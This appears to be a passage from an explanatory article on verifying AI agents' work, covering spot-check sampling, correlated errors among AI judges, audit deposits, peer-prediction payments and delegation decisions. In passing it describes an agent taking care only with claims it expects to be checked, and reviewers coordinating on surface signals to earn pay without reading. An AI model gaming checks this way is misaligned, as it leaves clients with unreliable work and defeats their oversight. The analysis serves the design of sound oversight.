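The expert therefore has a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. Raising this to 95% would require checking 21 claims. If only one claim is false, a sample of ten has a 25% chance of including it, so the client should have the two growth rates checked whether or not they fall in the random sample.

If the expert recognises a false claim only 60% of the time, rather than every time, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of ten drops from 70% to 49%. Finding no false claims in the sample also doesn't rule out a large number in the full set. If nine of the 40 claims were false, about 5% of samples would still contain none of them.

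Finding one false claim in a sample of ten suggests that the whole report contains about four, so the client should check the rest or send the report back. The client should also choose the sample after delivery, because otherwise the agent could be careful only with the claims it expects the client to check.

When checks are cheap, there may be no reason to sample. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming's rule that, under certain conditions, a factory keeps its total costs lowest by inspecting either every incoming part or none. By this rule, if a tenth of the report's claims are false and a perfect check costs $1.16 per claim, checking them all saves money once an undetected false claim costs more than $11.60 on average. Sampling is more useful when the client doesn't know the error rate or when the only good checker is an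 expensive expert.

### Majority votes and shared errors

The client could also ask several reviewers to judge the whole report. Suppose each of three reviewers accepts a bad report with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A majority accepts it if exactly two of them do or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

Tripling the work therefore cuts the false-accept rate by just over a quarter. Requiring all three reviewers to accept cuts it to 0.027, but if each accepts 90% of good reports, all three will accept only 73% of them.

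A majority vote helps less when reviewers share errors. As a simple model, suppose all three reviewers give the same verdict on a share r of reports, as if only one had read them, and judge the rest independently. The majority's false-accept rate is then 0.3r + 0.216(1 − r). In this model, r is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The table uses r = 0.39, a value measured for AI judges.

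| Rule for accepting | False accepts, independent reviewers | False accepts, correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| At least two of three accept | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| All three accept | 2.7% | 13.3% |

The shared errors do the most damage to unanimous verdicts, which are the ones a client is most likely to trust.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine AI models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth, if their errors have an average correlation φ, is

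k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

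Questions with clearer answers show much the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote among models cannot succeed on a question they all get wrong. All 67 models in that study failed on the same 5.2% of problems from a mathematics test, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. They all failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers, which is closer to open-ended work than choosing from a list.

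Choosing reviewers from different developers seems an obvious remedy, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does report higher correlations between models from the same developer. But it also reports that more accurate models share more errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity may achieve little. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

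p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In one of the tests, which read verdicts from the models' internal activity, using models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two reviewers with error rates of 0.3, that would reduce shared false accepts from 16.6% to 14.5%. Cutting both error rates to 0.2 would reduce them to 9.8%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. In the actual tests, mixing families made only a small and inconsistent difference to shared false accepts.

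Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The client asks each model whether a claim is true, such as that Alphabet grew faster than Microsoft, and separately asks whether its opposite is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check can't detect a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

A second AI reviewer is still useful for deciding what a person should read. Kota had three models settle 1,189 questions about past events. Voting beat the best single model by only one percentage point, and debate made the models less accurate than any of the three alone. But all three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those, so people could concentrate on the rest. How far a client can rely on agreement varies with the task, given how often Kohli's unanimous judges were wrong.

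### Audits that make honest work pay

Checks can also discourage bad work. Suppose an agent's operator receives a payment w for each job and can save an amount k by doing it poorly. The client audits a share a of jobs, and an audit detects poor work with probability d. If that happens, the operator loses the payment and a deposit L. Poor work then costs the operator a·d·(w + L) on average, so honest work pays at least as well when

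a·d·(w + L) ≥ k

With w = $100, k = $60, L = $200 and d = 0.5, the client must audit at least

60 / (0.5 × 300) = 0.4

or 40% of jobs. Without a deposit, even auditing every job would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be only $50. With audits of just 10% of jobs, the deposit would have to be $1,100.

The inequality is very sensitive to d. If a cheap substitute looks so much like honest work that an audit detects it only 5% of the time, auditing 40% of jobs requires a deposit of $2,900. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) treats this as the hardest case for networks that check AI work by sampling outputs. In these networks, a deposit large enough to deter cheating by itself will often be impractical, so the operator's reputation and future income have to provide much of the incentive.

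The model leaves out several things, including reputation and false alarms. *TAO* (2025), a design for verifying neural network computations, includes false alarms in its own version. If an audit wrongly fails honest work with probability h, the inequality becomes a·(d − h)·(w + L) ≥ k. With h = 0.1, the client in the example has to audit 50% of jobs instead of 40%. An honest operator would also lose an average of $15 per job to false alarms, and might leave unless the client paid more.

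The model also assumes that the auditor does the audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the auditor also responds to rewards. Suppose an audit costs the auditor $20 and catching poor work earns $100, with no penalty for false alarms. If more than 80% of jobs are honest, auditing loses money and the auditor stops, which makes poor work profitable again. The only equilibrium has 20% poor work. A larger deposit reduces how often the auditor has to check, but it doesn't change the share of poor work, which depends on the auditor's rewards. Planting some poor work and paying the auditor for finding it would keep audits worthwhile even if every operator were honest.

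Penalties only deter poor work that someone chooses to do. If an operator doesn't know that the agent misread a source, a penalty can't deter them from submitting the work, although a deposit may encourage them to test the agent better.

### Measuring the reviewers

To use any of these formulas, the client needs to know how often reviewers are wrong. The client can measure this by planting errors in the work, but, as in *Time to REFLECT*, a change in length or style must not reveal them. The test should also include work known to be good, because planted errors don't measure false rejects.

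Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims that specialists with PhD-level knowledge were checking in their own fields. The specialists judged 87 of the 143 correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the hidden claims were false, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the specialists recognised all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones.

The specialists did much better when they could compare their verdicts with an AI agent's verdict and evidence. In the first round, they corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes and made only four new ones because of wrong advice from the agent. After two more rounds with stronger agents, 90.9% of the verdicts were right. In a simulation where the specialists ruled on only half of their disagreements with the agents, 85.3% were still right. Some of the improvement probably came from seeing the same claims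 repeatedly, and a client with a single report would not want to pay for repeated reviews.

Later outcomes provide a second measure, but they usually cover only accepted work. If a reviewer accepts 60 of 100 reports and six turn out to be bad, those outcomes don't show how many of the 40 rejected reports were good. If the client has an expert examine ten randomly chosen rejected reports and three are good, about 12 of the 40 were probably good. On that estimate, the reviewer accepted 54 of about 66 good reports (82%) and six of about 34 bad ones (18%). These figures are rough because the expert examined only ten rejected reports.

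### Paying reviewers when nobody knows the truth

When no trusted verdict is available, a client can pay reviewers based on how their verdicts compare, a method called peer prediction. The simplest version pays two reviewers whenever they agree, but they could collect the full payment by accepting every output. Better versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does.

Suppose half of a set of reports are good, and two honest reviewers each judge a report correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the reports, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the payment is $1 times the agreement rate above chance, they earn 18 cents per report. Reviewers who accept everything always agree, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

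The weakness is that reviewers can coordinate on something easy to see. If half the reports are longer than 20 pages and both reviewers accept exactly those, they always agree, while chance agreement is still 50%, so they earn 50 cents per report without reading any. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when reviewers can see such signals, no scheme of this kind that relies only on their verdicts can guarantee that honest reviewing pays them best.

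Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which an expert checks a random share of the work. The reviewer's pay for those items depends on agreeing with the expert, and the reviewer gets a flat fee for the rest. They proved that this needs fewer expert verdicts than combining expert checks with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined. Suppose careful reading costs a reviewer $6 of effort and raises the chance of matching the expert from 50% to 80%. With a $100 bonus for a match, careful reading earns an extra $30 on average when the expert checks, so the expert has to check at least 20% of the reports to make the effort worthwhile. If expert verdicts are very expensive, peer prediction may still save money, and *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a way to calculate how much.

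In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt peer prediction to language models. A model's answer scores higher the more it helps a separate "expert" model predict other models' answers. They prove that answering honestly is the highest-scoring equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. With many varied participants, honesty is still close to an equilibrium even if their beliefs differ. In an experiment, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through deliberately harmful training, even though the expert model was about 60 times smaller.

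The proof assumes that each model has a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts, so it doesn't cover coordination on low-effort signals like length. Models that learned from similar text may share many such signals. They may also share honest mistakes, as with the questions on Colombian law, and a model that reports a common misconception will predict the others' answers well.

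### When to delegate

A client can choose between doing a job personally, delegating it without a check, and delegating it with one. Let C be the cost of doing it personally, w the agent's price, c the cost of a check and H the harm from accepting a bad output. As before, p is the base rate of good outputs, and the check accepts good outputs with probability s and bad ones with probability f. If the client does the job properly and redoes anything the check rejects, the expected costs are:

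- Do it personally: C
- Delegate without a check: w + (1 − p)H
- Delegate with a check: w + c + (1 − p)fH + [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]C

The rule is to choose the lowest. The table uses C = $2,000, w = $100, c = $300, p = 0.6, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

| Harm from a false accept | Do it personally | Delegate without a check | Delegate with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | **$500** | $1,200 |
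| $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,100 | **$1,680** |
| $10,000 | **$2,000** | $4,100 | $2,280 |

The client should delegate without a check if the harm is below $3,500, delegate with a check if it is between $3,500 and about $7,700, and otherwise do the job personally. With a better agent, whose base rate is 90%, the upper limit for delegating rises to about $43,000. With a base rate of 10%, this check is never the best choice, because the client would have to redo most of the jobs. The client should then delegate without a check if the harm is below about $2,100, and otherwise do the job personally.

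*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar abrupt switches in a more detailed model, where a small difference in someone's ability to check can completely change the best choice. It also shows how the choice can go wrong when the person making it doesn't bear the full harm. In the last row of the table, an employee who would bear only a fifth of the $10,000 harm would prefer delegating without a check, at an expected cost of $900, to doing $2,000 of work. The organisation's expected cost from that choice would be $4,100.

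The client will rarely know these quantities exactly, but can check whether the rule gives a different choice with a pessimistic base rate and false-accept rate. If it does, a few planted errors or a small expert audit may be worth paying for before delegating. If a false accept could do irreversible harm that nobody can put a price on, the client should delegate only the parts that an outcome proof can cover.
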